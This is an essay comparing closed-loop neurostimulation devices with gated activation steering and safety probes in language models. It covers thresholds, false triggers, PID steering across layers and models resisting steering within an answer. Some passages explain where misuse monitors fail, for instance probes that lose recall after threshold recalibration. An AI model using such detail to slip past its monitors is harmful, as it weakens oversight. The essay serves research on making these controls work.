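
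Precision measured on a benchmark can therefore mislead. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking only at high-value decision points, where the target state is more common.

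Precision also depends on where developers set the threshold. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tested several thresholds for a gate that steers models from plain refusals towards constructive alternatives. Thresholds below zero caught most of the relevant prompts but opened the gate for too many others. Of the thresholds tested, zero gave the best overall accuracy in both models.

Like a probe on a very long prompt, a gate that checks every token has many chances to make a mistake. With a false-trigger rate of 0.1% per token and independent errors, the chance of at least one false trigger in a 500-token answer is:

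1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Bringing this down to 1% would require a gate that makes only about one error in 50,000 tokens. Errors are probably not independent, though, since neighbouring tokens share most of their context. False triggers would then cluster, affecting fewer answers but steering each of them for longer.

### What a false trigger costs

In adaptive DBS, the limits on the current also limit the harm a false trigger can do. In the eight-patient study, the upper limit averaged 2.28 milliamps among patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation at the same electrode contact, compared with 2.04 milliamps under continuous stimulation. A false trigger gave them only slightly more current than they had received all day under continuous stimulation. That can still matter, as some patients had more involuntary movement or slurred speech while clinicians were adjusting the settings.

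A false trigger in a gated model likewise does no more harm than always-on steering would at that token, provided the strength α is the same. The harm depends on what the steering does. A small change from activation capping may go unnoticed, but if the vector makes the model refuse, a harmless user can be left without an answer.

In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from false triggers in a speech model that can listen while it talks. When a user interrupts, a brief push towards a listening state helps the model catch the first words. In one model, this raised correct answers from 28% to 45%. They then applied the same push at random wrong moments. Answer quality fell gradually as false triggers became more frequent, so an occasional one did little damage.

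False triggers did more harm in a study of mathematical reasoning by Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*. Theron inserted a note of low confidence into a model's working and compared the results with a note of high confidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the low-confidence note raised the share of correct final answers by 10.2 percentage points when it followed a mistake, and lowered it by 13.0 points when it followed sound reasoning. Intervening helps on balance only if precision exceeds:

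loss from a false trigger / (gain from a correct trigger + loss from a false trigger)

For Llama, the break-even precision is 13.0 / 23.2, or 56%. It ranged from about 20% to 81% across four models and two kinds of instruction. The formula holds for any intervention, but these figures don't apply directly to steering because Theron changed the text rather than the activations.

The formula also shows when low precision is acceptable. If preventing one harmful answer is worth spoiling 100 harmless ones, the break-even precision is 1/101, or about 1%. A gate with 9% precision would then be well worth using. If a model update raised the gate's false-positive rate from 1% to 15%, as in the Mistral example, precision would fall to 0.7% and the gate would do more harm than good.

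### When to recalibrate a gate

Like implants, models need recalibration because they compare a fixed threshold with a signal whose range can shift. The causes of the shift differ. A patient's signal changes with sleep, medication and healing, even if nobody touches the device, whereas a model with frozen weights produces almost exactly the same activations whenever it processes the same text. When Shire and Kim ran the same weights on two types of processor, the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value.

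A gate's false-trigger rate should therefore drift only when there is a change in the model's inputs, weights or deployment, which includes the prompt format and the instructions developers place before each conversation. A change in inputs alone can raise the rate. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of benign prompts from one collection of chatbot conversations flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of benign prompts from another.

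Clinicians have to review thresholds periodically, but developers can tie most checks to known events, such as a model update or new standing instructions. Changes in what users ask come without notice, so developers also need to watch how often the gate opens. If it starts to open more often, they can rescore the stored prompts to help find the cause. If those scores haven't changed, the increase comes from the incoming conversations.

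Recalibrating on live data is risky in both fields. Shire and Kim tried setting the new threshold from unlabelled traffic, so that it flagged the same share of prompts as before the update. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% in the meantime, the threshold rose too, and the probe detected only 21% to 32% of the harmful ones. An implant that kept resetting its threshold to the 75th percentile of recent beta power could fail in the same way. If the patient got worse and beta power rose throughout the day, the threshold would rise with it, and the device would deliver no more stimulation than before.

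## Setting the dose and keeping the loop stable

A device with a signal and a threshold still needs a rule for how far and how fast to change the current. If the current changes too slowly, the patient is undertreated for a while. If it changes too abruptly, the patient may feel tingling, and the change can disturb the sensor enough to trigger the device again.

### On/off, dual-threshold and PID control

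On/off control switches the current between two levels, as in the single-threshold mode of ADAPT-PD that Stanslaski and colleagues describe. The device updates its measure of beta power every 100 milliseconds. Once the power has stayed above the threshold for 200 to 500 milliseconds, depending on the clinician's setting, the current rises from its lower limit to its upper limit over another 250 milliseconds. It falls in the same way. After each change, the device discards the signal for 550 milliseconds by default.

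The full current therefore arrives 450 to 750 milliseconds after beta power crosses the threshold. The mode is meant to shorten beta bursts that last more than 500 milliseconds, but at the slower settings a 600-millisecond burst would end before the full current arrived.

The dual-threshold mode is much slower. Unless the clinician changes the defaults, the signal must stay past a threshold for 1.2 to 2 seconds, and the current then takes 2.5 minutes to rise or 5 minutes to fall. Brief errors therefore matter less. If the limits are 0.6 milliamps apart, a ten-second artefact raises the current by only 0.04 milliamps at the default rate. In single-threshold mode, the same artefact would hold the current at its upper limit for most of the ten seconds.

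Earlier studies of both modes let the current fall to zero, and symptoms sometimes returned in at least one of them. The ADAPT-PD clinicians therefore set the lower limit at a current that still controlled the patient's symptoms.

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adjusts the dose continuously. It starts from the error e, the target minus the measured value, and computes a correction u:

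u = K_p e + K_i (sum of past errors) + K_d (latest change in the error)

The three K values set the weight of each term. Suppose the target is 100 and a disturbance lowers the measured value to 70. If the controller has only the first term, set to restore half a unit for each unit of error, the value settles at 80. The remaining error of 20, called the steady-state error, produces a correction of 10, and a larger correction would require a larger error.

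A larger K_p shrinks the leftover error but can make the loop unstable. If the controller restored two units per unit of error, and each correction took effect one step late, the error would go from 30 to −30, then 90, then −150. The second term can also remove the leftover error, because the sum of past errors keeps growing until the error reaches zero. However, it can push the value past the target. The third term counters this by reducing the correction as the error shrinks.

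### A device that triggers itself

Fast control is difficult because a change in current also changes what the electrodes record. *Concurrent stimulation and sensing in bi-directional brain interfaces* (Ansó, Benjaber and colleagues, 2022) tested on/off control in three Parkinson's patients, with the current rising from zero to its usual level in 200 to 300 milliseconds. In all three, the device began to trigger itself. Each change in current caused an electrical disturbance of more than 50 microvolts, over ten times the size of the beta rhythm the device was tracking. The detector registered the disturbance as a beta burst and changed the current again, so the stimulation cycled on and off regardless of the patient's state.

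The device records from two contacts, one on each side of the stimulating contact, and uses the difference between them. Interference that reaches both contacts equally should cancel out if their electrical impedance matches, but across 14 patients the impedance of paired contacts typically differed by 15% to 20%. The remaining interference takes time to die away in the device's filters. Ansó and colleagues reproduced the disturbance with electrical components in place of tissue and with electrodes in salt water, so it doesn't depend on brain activity.

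Discarding the signal for at least 700 milliseconds after each change stopped the cycling, but the patient then received too little stimulation when the next real burst came. In another patient, the researchers combined several smaller remedies:

- They filtered out more of the slow electrical drift.
- They analysed the signal in shorter windows, which measure its frequency less precisely.
- They discarded the signal for 550 milliseconds after each change.
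- They varied the current only between 2 and 2.6 milliamps.

In a representative ten-second recording, the stimulation then appeared to follow the brain signal. The last remedy, narrowing the range of current, leaves the device less able to adapt the treatment.

Interference from the heart can also affect stimulation. *Being Guided by Your Brain or by Your Heart?* (Sousa and Tinkhauser, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man whose pulse generator was in the left side of his chest, near the heart, because he played tennis right-handed. His supposed beta signal had regular peaks at 89 a minute, which repeatedly triggered stimulation in single-threshold mode. In dual-threshold mode, raising his arms weakened the interference, and the current slowly fell.

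Sousa and Tinkhauser recommend that clinicians do this arms-up test when they set up a device. Long-term recordings may not reveal the problem, because both beta power and heart activity tend to fall at night and rise during the day. A device driven by the heartbeat could therefore follow a daily pattern that looks right, and might even help the patient.

A single test at the start may not be enough either. *Medtronic Percept™ recorded LFP pre-processing to remove noise and cardiac signals* reports heartbeat artefacts in all participants with an older type of lead and in half of those with a newer type designed for sensing. In three of the four affected participants with newer leads, the artefact first became visible around month 15. The participants' electrodes were in a different part of the brain from those used for Parkinson's disease, so the rates may differ in Parkinson's patients.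 Koeglsperger and colleagues note that the only safeguards built into today's devices are smoothing, limits on the stimulation current and waiting periods, which don't deal adequately with artefacts from movement or outside interference.

### Steady stimulation of the spinal cord

Closed-loop spinal cord stimulation uses the measured nerve response to keep the effect of each pulse steady. Earlier stimulators used a motion sensor to adjust the current to the patient's posture. According to *History of SCS and patient-focused innovations*, a manufacturer's account, patients still received too much stimulation when they laughed, coughed or stretched, because the sensor didn't distinguish these movements. A stimulator that measures the nerve response doesn't need to recognise each movement.

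The response, the ECAP, has a peak, a trough and a second peak. *Closed-loop SCS and sensing* describes its amplitude as the voltage difference between the trough and the second peak. The ECAP comes mainly from fibres that carry touch rather than pain, and it grows as a pulse activates more of them.

Parker, Karantonis and Single (2020), in *Hypothesis for the mechanism of action of ECAP-controlled closed-loop systems*, show why a fixed current gives uneven results. In one patient, the nerve fibres were most sensitive to the current when the patient lay face up and least sensitive when the patient sat, so some currents produced a response in one posture and none in another.

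Parker and colleagues also compared a week of stimulation in two patients from the EVOKE trial. In the closed-loop patient, 97.6% of pulses produced a response between the level the patient could just feel and the highest level they found comfortable. In the open-loop patient, only 61.4% did, while 26.8% were too weak and 11.8% too strong. Parker and colleagues work for the manufacturer and chose these two patients to highlight a difference that seemed common, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its average effect.

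The proposed explanation for the better pain relief in EVOKE depends on a non-linear dose response. Parker and colleagues suggest that pulses below a certain level do nothing, pulses above it help, and pulses above a higher level cause side effects. Suppose the useful range is 2 to 8 units. A device that always delivers 5 stays within that range, while one that alternates between 1 and 9 has the same average dose but never delivers a pulse within it. Patients on a fixed current may also turn it down to avoid the strongest pulses, which makes more of the other pulses too weak.

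The number of active fibres still varies under the loop. Marks and colleagues explain that when the cord moves away from the electrodes, the current activates fewer fibres and the electrodes pick up less of the response from each. If the recorded response per fibre fell by half, the device would have to activate twice as many fibres to reach the same target. They judge this variation to be smaller than the variation under a fixed current, so the loop can still help.

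Steering might also benefit from a loop that regulates only the delivered dose. If a fixed α has a strong effect on one prompt and almost none on another, a controller that evens out the effect could help even without a probe for harmful text. This is an inference, and it depends on whether the effect of a given α varies that much.

### PID control across the layers of a model

Nguyen and Vu apply PID control to steering, with the model's layers in place of time. The error r(k) is the average activation at layer k on texts with the wanted behaviour minus the average on texts with the unwanted behaviour. The vector added at that layer is:

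u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

Each r is a long list of numbers, but this example uses single numbers for simplicity. Suppose the error is 4, 3 and 2 at the first three layers, with K_p = 1, K_i = 0.1 and K_d = 0.05. At the third layer, the proportional term is 2. The integral term adds 0.7, which is 0.1 times the sum of the earlier errors. The derivative term subtracts 0.05 because the error fell by 1 from the previous layer. The total is 2.65.

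In the sequential version of the method, the researchers steer the earlier layers before measuring the error at the next one, so each new vector reflects the effect of the earlier ones. Nguyen and Vu argue that common steering methods amount to proportional control and should therefore leave a steady-state error. They tested this in an untrained 150-layer network and in the trained model Qwen2.5-3B. With proportional control alone, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the sum of past errors brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and the third term reduced the overshoot.

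They then used the method to reduce toxic text. The table compares their method with the sequential method it builds on, which has only the proportional term. Lower perplexity and higher MMLU scores are better.

| Model and method | Toxic output | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, no steering | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, proportional only | 0.68% | 14.92 | 51.8 |
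| Gemma 2 2B, PID | 0.51% | 15.22 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, no steering | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, proportional only | 1.21% | 9.83 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, PID | 0.72% | 9.56 | 64.5 |

Proportional control removed most of the toxicity. PID control reduced it further in both models, but in Gemma it also did slightly more damage, so the extra reduction there might just come from stronger steering. The result in Llama is more convincing because all three measures improved. The figures are averages of ten runs, and toxicity rates varied between runs by about as much as they differed between the two methods.

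The loop in this method runs only while the researchers compute the vectors. They average the error over a set of training prompts, and the finished vectors are the same for every user and token, so the steering is always on. Similarly, a clinician might use brain recordings to adjust a stimulator and then leave it at a fixed setting. Activation capping responds to each input, so it is closer to a live proportional controller.

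### Fitting the strength to each case

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) from the AI company Goodfire give evidence that the same push can have very different effects. They took an activation from ordinary text, rotated it by small angles without changing its length, and passed each version through several of the model's layers. Where a small rotation made little difference to the output, the layers were drawing nearby activations together. The researchers call a region where this happens a basin.

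Activations from ordinary text lay in these basins, usually with a barrier between any two of them where a small rotation made a large difference. Artificial activations with similar statistics shared one basin, but they behaved more like natural ones as they passed through more layers. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers pull disturbed activations back towards regions that produce coherent text.

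This would make steering's dose response non-linear. A push that stays within the original basin might have almost no effect, because later layers undo much of it. A slightly larger push that crosses the barrier could change the model's behaviour abruptly, and a much larger one could overshoot the target basin. Researchers who tested only the small push would wrongly conclude that the vector didn't work.

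Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. For each token, their adaptive method located the neighbouring basin and set the strength to move the activation to its lowest point. If the activation already seemed to be in the Chinese basin, the method left it unchanged. They compared this method with the original vector, the best single strength found on 1,000 training examples, and an ideal method that used the best strength for each test case, chosen after the results were known.

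The table shows how often the model's most probable next token was clearly Chinese or clearly not. The rest were neutral tokens, such as punctuation. Each test used 10,000 tokens. The vector and the tuned strength came from Wikipedia text, so the other web text shows how well each method generalises.

| Strength | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, other web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text |
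|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2% | 18.7% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.2% | 8.2% | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 10.6% | 6.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Ideal for each case | 4.4% | 3.9% | 79.1% | 82.4% |

The paper reports that, on the other web text, the adaptive method cut non-Chinese tokens by 19% (1.6 percentage points) and raised Chinese ones by 4% (3.1 points). On Wikipedia, the gains were only 0.6 and 1.0 points. Fitting the strength to each case beat a fixed strength, and all the differences were statistically significant, but tuning the fixed strength had already achieved most of the improvement. Similarly, retuning continuous DBS may account for much of the apparent benefit of adaptive DBS.

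The ideal method did much better on Wikipedia, so the way of choosing the strength could be improved. The test checks only the script of the next token, so a model could pass by producing Chinese characters that make no sense in context.

### What a gate can measure of its own effect

In another experiment, Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its answer, moving the activation into a basin associated with refusal. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens tended to stay in the refusal basin without further steering. This is a single example, but it suggests that brief steering can sometimes do as much as continuous steering. A false trigger at the start of an answer could therefore spoil the whole answer.

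These lasting effects make it harder for a gate to control its dose. A gate placed before the steered layer can detect steering only through the words the model has already written.

Steering also affects later tokens by a route this gate can't measure. In the layers above the steered one, attention stores information about each token for later tokens to look up. If the model was steered at a token, that token's stored information carries the effect forward even after the gate has closed. A gate placed above the steered layer can pick up this stored context. Models may also correct themselves in words after steering, which is a separate process from the pull of the basins.

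### A toy loop

A simple calculation shows how a gate can keep switching even when its signal is perfectly accurate. This is an illustration, with numbers that don't come from a real model. Let x stand for the strength of an unwanted state. At each step it changes as follows:

x becomes 0.8x + 0.2 − 0.4g

The gate g is 1 when steering is on and 0 when it is off. Without steering, x drifts towards 1, and with constant steering it drifts towards −1.

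If x starts at 0.6 and steering is on whenever x is above 0.5, the first step takes x to 0.28, so steering stops. Then x rises to 0.42 and 0.54, and steering starts again. Steering keeps firing every three or four steps, and x never settles, moving between about 0.2 and 0.6.

With two thresholds, steering starts when x rises above 0.5 and stops only when x falls below 0. From 0.6, x falls to 0.28, 0.02 and −0.18 before steering stops, then takes four steps to climb back above 0.5. Steering restarts every six or seven steps, about half as often as before, but x swings more widely, between about −0.2 and 0.6. The gate is also open for 38% of steps, up from 30%.

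Like the dual-threshold mode in ADAPT-PD, the second rule changes nothing while the signal is between the thresholds. The implant holds its current at an intermediate level in that range, but this gate stays either fully on or fully off.

A graded gate can avoid the switching. With g = x/2, the formula becomes 0.6x + 0.2, and x falls from 0.6 to 0.56, then to 0.54, and settles at 0.5. But the gate never closes. The result is weak always-on steering, at a quarter of full strength, and the unwanted state stays at the level that used to trigger the gate.

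### Feedback, dose response and noise

Switching back and forth, overshoot and steady-state error can also occur with gates that run at every token, because these problems come from feedback itself, whether in tissue or software. Developers could study how often they occur in real gated models by recording when the gate opens and closes during long answers.

Non-linear dose response also carries over to models, where there is direct evidence of it. Marks and colleagues warn that raising the current doesn't always bring a matching improvement, and that stimulating the hippocampus too strongly can trigger abnormal activity instead of suppressing it. The basins in Llama are unrelated to hippocampal biology, but the practical consequence is similar. Developers can't assume that doubling α will double the effect, or that an effect seen at one strength will continue smoothly at the next.

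The implants' problem with electrical noise does not carry over to AI models. A model has no mismatched contacts, heartbeat or filter that needs time to settle, so a gate does not need to discard its signal for half a second after each change. Steering can still distort a probe's reading, but this distortion tends to close the gate too early, whereas the electrical disturbance in the implants that Ansó and colleagues tested triggered the device again.

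The distortion is also easier to remove in a model. If a linear probe reads the activations just after the vector is added, developers know exactly how much the vector changed the score and can subtract that amount. An implant can't subtract the disturbance as precisely, because it depends on the contact between electrode and tissue. In a model, the subtraction is no longer exact if the probe reads activations several layers later, because the layers in between transform the vector's effect.

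## Tolerance, adaptation and benefits that build up slowly

Stimulation that works well in the first weeks can lose its effect within months. *Rescue Thalamotomy for Habituation to Deep Brain Stimulation in Essential Tremor* (Kiselev and Babchenko, 2026) describes a 68-year-old man with essential tremor, a common disorder that makes the hands shake during movement. His tremor eased after surgeons implanted DBS electrodes on both sides of his brain, but it began to return three months later. After clinicians tried new settings for a year without success, surgeons destroyed a small part of his thalamus, a deep brain structure in the tremor circuit.

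Doctors call this kind of loss "tolerance" or "habituation". With epilepsy implants, the benefit instead grows over years. Both effects may come from plasticity, the nervous system's ability to change its own connections. Marks and colleagues say plasticity can help a treatment or work against it. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so it matters which findings depend on plasticity.

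### Why tremor returns under stimulation

Tolerance is only one possible reason. Peters and Tisch (2021), in *Habituation After Deep Brain Stimulation in Tremor Syndromes*, discuss several others:

- The disease may have progressed.
- The electrode may lie a few millimetres from the best position. An electrode that moved after surgery would cause the same problem.
- Implanting an electrode injures a little tissue, which can suppress tremor by itself for a while.
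- A placebo effect may have faded.

Researchers separate tolerance from disease progression by measuring tremor with the stimulator on and off, then repeating both measurements years later. Suppose a patient scores 40 with the stimulator off and 16 with it on, a benefit of 24 points. If the later scores are 50 and 26, the disease has progressed but the benefit is still 24 points. If they are 40 and 26, the disease is stable and the benefit has shrunk to 14 points, which suggests tolerance.

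Peters and Tisch found seven long-term studies of essential tremor that allow this comparison. Stimulation became slightly more effective in one study, and in the other six it had lost 4% to 42% of its original effect by the last assessment. (Kiselev and Babchenko give this range as the share of patients affected, apparently by mistake.) For most of these changes, Peters and Tisch could not establish whether they were statistically significant. In five of the studies, 24% to 59% of patients dropped out or did not qualify for the analysis. These patients often included people whose tremor was getting worse, so the true loss may be larger.

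The on/off comparison can also overstate the benefit, because tremor can rebound when the stimulator is turned off and become worse than it was before surgery. Some studies waited only 30 minutes before taking the "off" measurement. Any remaining rebound would raise that score and hide some of the tolerance.

*Loss of long‐term benefit from VIM‐DBS in essential tremor* (Bai, Yin and colleagues, 2021) pooled 18 studies with 533 patients. After at least four years, tremor scores were still about 40% better than before surgery, so most of these patients still had some benefit from the treatment. The researchers diagnosed tolerance when the loss of benefit was significantly larger than the progression of the disease. Hand function met this test, though only three studies supplied data on it, and the general motor score did not. The researchers attribute the decline in daily activities to both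 tolerance and progression in their abstract, but to progression alone in the discussion.

Direct evidence also supports disease progression as an explanation for lost benefit. *Management of essential tremor deep brain stimulation-induced side effects* cites a study in which patients without DBS worsened about as much as patients with it. But progression doesn't explain losses within weeks well. Peters and Tisch describe a study in which tremor improved as soon as clinicians optimised the settings, but the gain had disappeared ten weeks later. A placebo response to the new settings might explain part of the temporary improvement.

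Some patients respond better again after a few days without stimulation, though the improvement rarely lasts. This is further evidence for tolerance rather than disease progression, because a short break is unlikely to reverse a progressive disease.

Tolerance probably occurs in some patients, but these studies can't establish how common it is. It seems to depend on the disease. According to *The role of the motor thalamus in deep brain stimulation*, the energy needed to control tremor rises faster in essential tremor than in Parkinson's disease. Most trials of adaptive DBS have enrolled Parkinson's patients, for whom tolerance may therefore be less of a problem.

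### Whether stimulating less often prevents tolerance

If constant stimulation causes tolerance, a device that stimulates only when needed might prevent it. Essential tremor suits this approach because the tremor appears mainly when the patient moves or holds a posture, so the device can switch off while the arm rests.

*Chronic embedded cortico-thalamic closed-loop deep brain stimulation* (Opri, Cernera and colleagues, 2020) tested on-demand stimulation in three patients with tremor. Electrodes on the surface of the brain detected arm movement, which triggered stimulation of the thalamus. In monthly tests over six months, tremor scores fell by an average of 33% with on-demand stimulation and 34% with continuous stimulation.

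In *Closed‐Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Essential Tremor*, He, Baig and colleagues (2021) used signals from the thalamus itself, so they didn't need the extra electrodes. Eight patients took part, though not all completed every test. The device was on for about 80% of the time during movements that provoke tremor and 13% of the time at rest. It suppressed tremor about as well as continuous stimulation, using 37% of the energy.

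These studies show that on-demand stimulation can match continuous stimulation in a short test, but not that it prevents tolerance. Opri's patients went back to continuous stimulation between visits, so they received on-demand stimulation for only a small part of the six months. Tests by He and colleagues took place four or five days after surgery, and their paper mentions less habituation only as a possible benefit. A five-year programme at the University of Washington, which Fra̧czek, Ferleger and colleagues (2021) review in *Closing the Loop With Cortical Sensing*, also compared its on-demand systems by tremor and energy use.

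A longer trial would need a trigger signal that lasts. *Usefulness of thalamic beta activity for closed-loop therapy in essential tremor* reports that beta power in the thalamus fell during tremor-provoking movement in 8 of 10 patients three months after surgery, and still did in 4 of 6 patients after two years. A long trial looks possible for some patients, but not for all.

Syfrah (2024) lists a trial that aims to enrol 25 people and switch their stimulation off automatically during sleep, partly to reduce the risk of habituation. Each participant will spend two weeks on this mode and two on continuous stimulation. Two weeks is probably too short to detect a difference in tolerance, because the fast losses described above appeared over ten weeks. Many clinics already advise patients to switch their devices off at night, but Peters and Tisch found no controlled study showing that this prevents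 tolerance.

Varying the stimulation may help more than reducing it. Peters and Tisch cite a study in which some patients alternated each week between two equally effective settings. After 12 weeks, these patients had lost less benefit than those who stayed on one setting. In another study, patients who alternated daily had no advantage after ten weeks. An on-demand device varies the current within seconds, so the weekly result is only weak evidence in its favor.

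Spinal cord stimulation can also stop working after a good start. The possible explanations are similar, and include tolerance, a shifted electrode, a fading placebo effect and a change in the pain itself. In the EVOKE trial, the share of patients with at least half their pain relieved fell by 12 percentage points between the first and third years in the open-loop group, and by 5 in the closed-loop group. Steadier stimulation may have slowed the loss, but we can't tell from these percentages why patients lost relief. Closed-loop spinal stimulation also regulates the effect of each pulse without waiting for pain, so even a real difference between the groups would not show that stimulating less often prevents tolerance.

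### Epilepsy implants that improve over years

The designers of RNS meant it to stop seizures as they start, much as an automatic defibrillator stops a dangerous heart rhythm. Its main trial randomly assigned 191 patients with implants to active or sham stimulation. *Responsive Neurostimulation for Seizure Control* (Boddeti, McAfee and colleagues, 2022) reports that average seizure frequency fell by 37.9% in the active group and 17.3% in the sham group. Stimulation helped, but a drop nearly half as large occurred without it.

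The median reduction in seizures kept growing after the blinded phase, from 44% after one year to 53% after two and 75% after nine. These figures have no sham group for comparison, so changes in medication and dissatisfied patients leaving the study may account for part of the rise.

A study that followed patients after the device's approval found an 82% reduction at about three years, larger than the earlier patients had reached at nine years. The two groups may have differed, but doctors had also gained experience in placing electrodes and choosing settings. Some of the earlier group's slow improvement may therefore reflect better programming rather than gradual changes in the brain.

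Rao and Rolston (2023), in *Unearthing the mechanisms of responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy*, argue that stopping seizures is probably not the main way RNS works. A device that worked by cutting seizures short should help quickly, but the benefits of RNS build up slowly. The recordings that implants store also rarely show clear examples of stimulation ending a seizure. Most patients receive hundreds or thousands of short bursts a day, far more than they have seizures, so most stimulation arrives between seizures.

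In 2019, Kokkinos and colleagues used recordings from 11 patients to separate the direct effects of stimulation from the indirect ones, as described by Boddeti and colleagues. Direct effects were changes in the recording within five seconds of stimulation. Indirect effects appeared at least 27 seconds after one stimulation and 11 seconds before the next, and included seizures that broke up or ended early without a pulse.

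Patients with indirect effects had better outcomes. For seizure duration, their odds of a good outcome were 28 times those of patients without such effects. For seizure frequency and severity, the odds ratio was infinite, which means one of the groups in the comparison was empty. This happens easily with 11 patients. Direct effects were not significantly linked to any of these outcomes, but a study this small could easily miss a link.

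The link with indirect effects is also partly circular, because seizures that end early by themselves are one of the indirect effects and shorter seizures are one of the outcomes. Such changes may be signs that a patient has improved without explaining why. Still, the study supports the view that the benefit extends beyond the seconds after a pulse.

### Slow change in brain networks

Epilepsy often involves a network of connected regions, so repeated stimulation could gradually make the network less likely to start a seizure. Rao and Rolston cite a study of long-term recordings in which connections between brain regions reorganised most in the patients who did best. This fits the idea that stimulation slowly changes the network, although having fewer seizures might itself alter the connections.

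Fan and colleagues measured brain activity in 31 patients before implantation and found that those with stronger connectivity did better afterward. This could help doctors choose patients, but it doesn't show that stimulation changed the network.

Short experiments have not produced lasting change. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2025) stimulated the seizure-producing area in eight patients between seizures, for 5 to 30 minutes at a time (*Interictal short-term high-frequency cortical stimulation modulates epileptogenic zone and distributed network*). Abnormal spikes fell from 174 a minute to 25, then returned to around their earlier rate as soon as stimulation stopped. If RNS does reorganise the network, it probably needs far more stimulation than this.

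Stimulation may help more when seizure risk is low, which the designers did not expect. Seizure risk rises and falls in cycles lasting from a day to several weeks, as does the rate of abnormal activity between seizures. Rao and Rolston describe a study in which patients did better when more of their stimulation fell in low-risk periods. They suggest that the brain may reorganise more readily when there is less abnormal activity. However, the study observed the timing of stimulation during ordinary treatment, so patients who were already doing well might have differed in other ways.

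An RNS device stimulates when it detects abnormal activity, so it tends to stimulate more in high-risk periods. If the finding about low-risk periods holds up, the device may often be stimulating when stimulation is less useful.

### What the trigger contributes

Doctors can also treat epilepsy with open-loop DBS of the thalamus, and its benefit grows slowly too. Boddeti and colleagues report that seizure frequency had fallen by at least half in 43% of patients after one year, and in up to 74% after seven. For RNS, the share of patients was 44% after one year and, according to Rao and Rolston, 73% after nine.

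The similarity raises doubts about how much the trigger contributes, but it isn't conclusive, because the two treatments stimulate different parts of the brain and doctors often choose DBS for patients whose seizures start in several places. RNS might do worse without its trigger even though DBS works well without one.

Some evidence does suggest that the trigger matters. Rao and Rolston cite an experiment in cats in which closed-loop stimulation suppressed abnormal spikes between seizures better than random stimulation. The experiment measured an immediate effect, though, and the long-term benefit for patients may have another cause. Hadar, Zelmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Neurostimulationist will see you now*, cite recent work suggesting that any intermittent stimulation between seizures might be enough to produce that benefit.

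Rao and Rolston propose a test in which doctors would set the detector to respond to a pattern that does not occur at the start of seizures. If patients still improved as much, stimulation at seizure onset would not be necessary. With this setting, the device would count seizures less reliably, so researchers would need another way to measure the outcome.

The same uncertainty can arise with AI models, because it comes from the choice of comparison and not from plasticity. Gated steering may reduce harmful answers even if the state that opens the gate has little to do with the reduction, and comparing it only with an unsteered model would not reveal this.

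### What frozen weights rule out

Steering a model with frozen weights can't produce tolerance across conversations. The same prompt, steering vector and strength α should have the same effect in the thousandth conversation as in the first, apart from random token sampling. An assistant that saves notes for later conversations is a partial exception, because steered text in the notes could influence later answers.

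Because the model's weights are frozen, the benefit of steering also can't build up over months. A trial of RNS that ends after a few weeks may miss most of the benefit, but developers can measure the effect of steering straight away. If a vector has no effect on a representative set of prompts, they have no reason to expect one after a year of use.

However, a model can counteract steering within a single answer, and training can change how it responds to steering later.

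### Recovery within an answer

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) found that a model sometimes returns to the user's question while steering is still pushing it off topic. The researchers asked five models to explain everyday skills and school subjects, and steered every token towards an unrelated concept. The concepts came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, often with recognisable meanings. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began to discuss standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant explanation.

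Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers. The new attempt was better in about half of these cases, or 3.8% of all steered answers. The four smaller models stayed below 1%, but they also differed in design and training, so size may not be the reason. The researchers counted only restarts that the model put into words, so unstated recoveries could be more common.

The models never restarted in 7,892 answers without steering, so restarts are not just a habit. McKenzie and colleagues also took the off-topic openings of steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered answers. About 95% of the unsteered restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones. Reading the off-topic text was therefore enough to cause a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering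 itself. Continued steering made recovery harder.

The researchers also tested whether the model stays on topic after a restart simply because its recent text is on topic. They scored the relevance of steered text in three situations:

| Text scored, with steering on | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Continuation with no on-topic text before it | 8.7 |
| Continuation after on-topic text supplied by the researchers | 30.4 |
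| The model's own text after it corrected itself | 54.5 |

The supplied text, which was as long as the model's own correction, accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from processes inside the model. Part of it could also be a selection effect, because the last row comes from answers in which the model had corrected itself, while the researchers did not select the other continuations for success.

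There is some evidence that features inside the model contribute to successful restarts. McKenzie and colleagues zeroed 26 features linked to self-correction, which lowered successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features with similar activity did not lower them. Most restarts remained, so these features explain only part of the behaviour.

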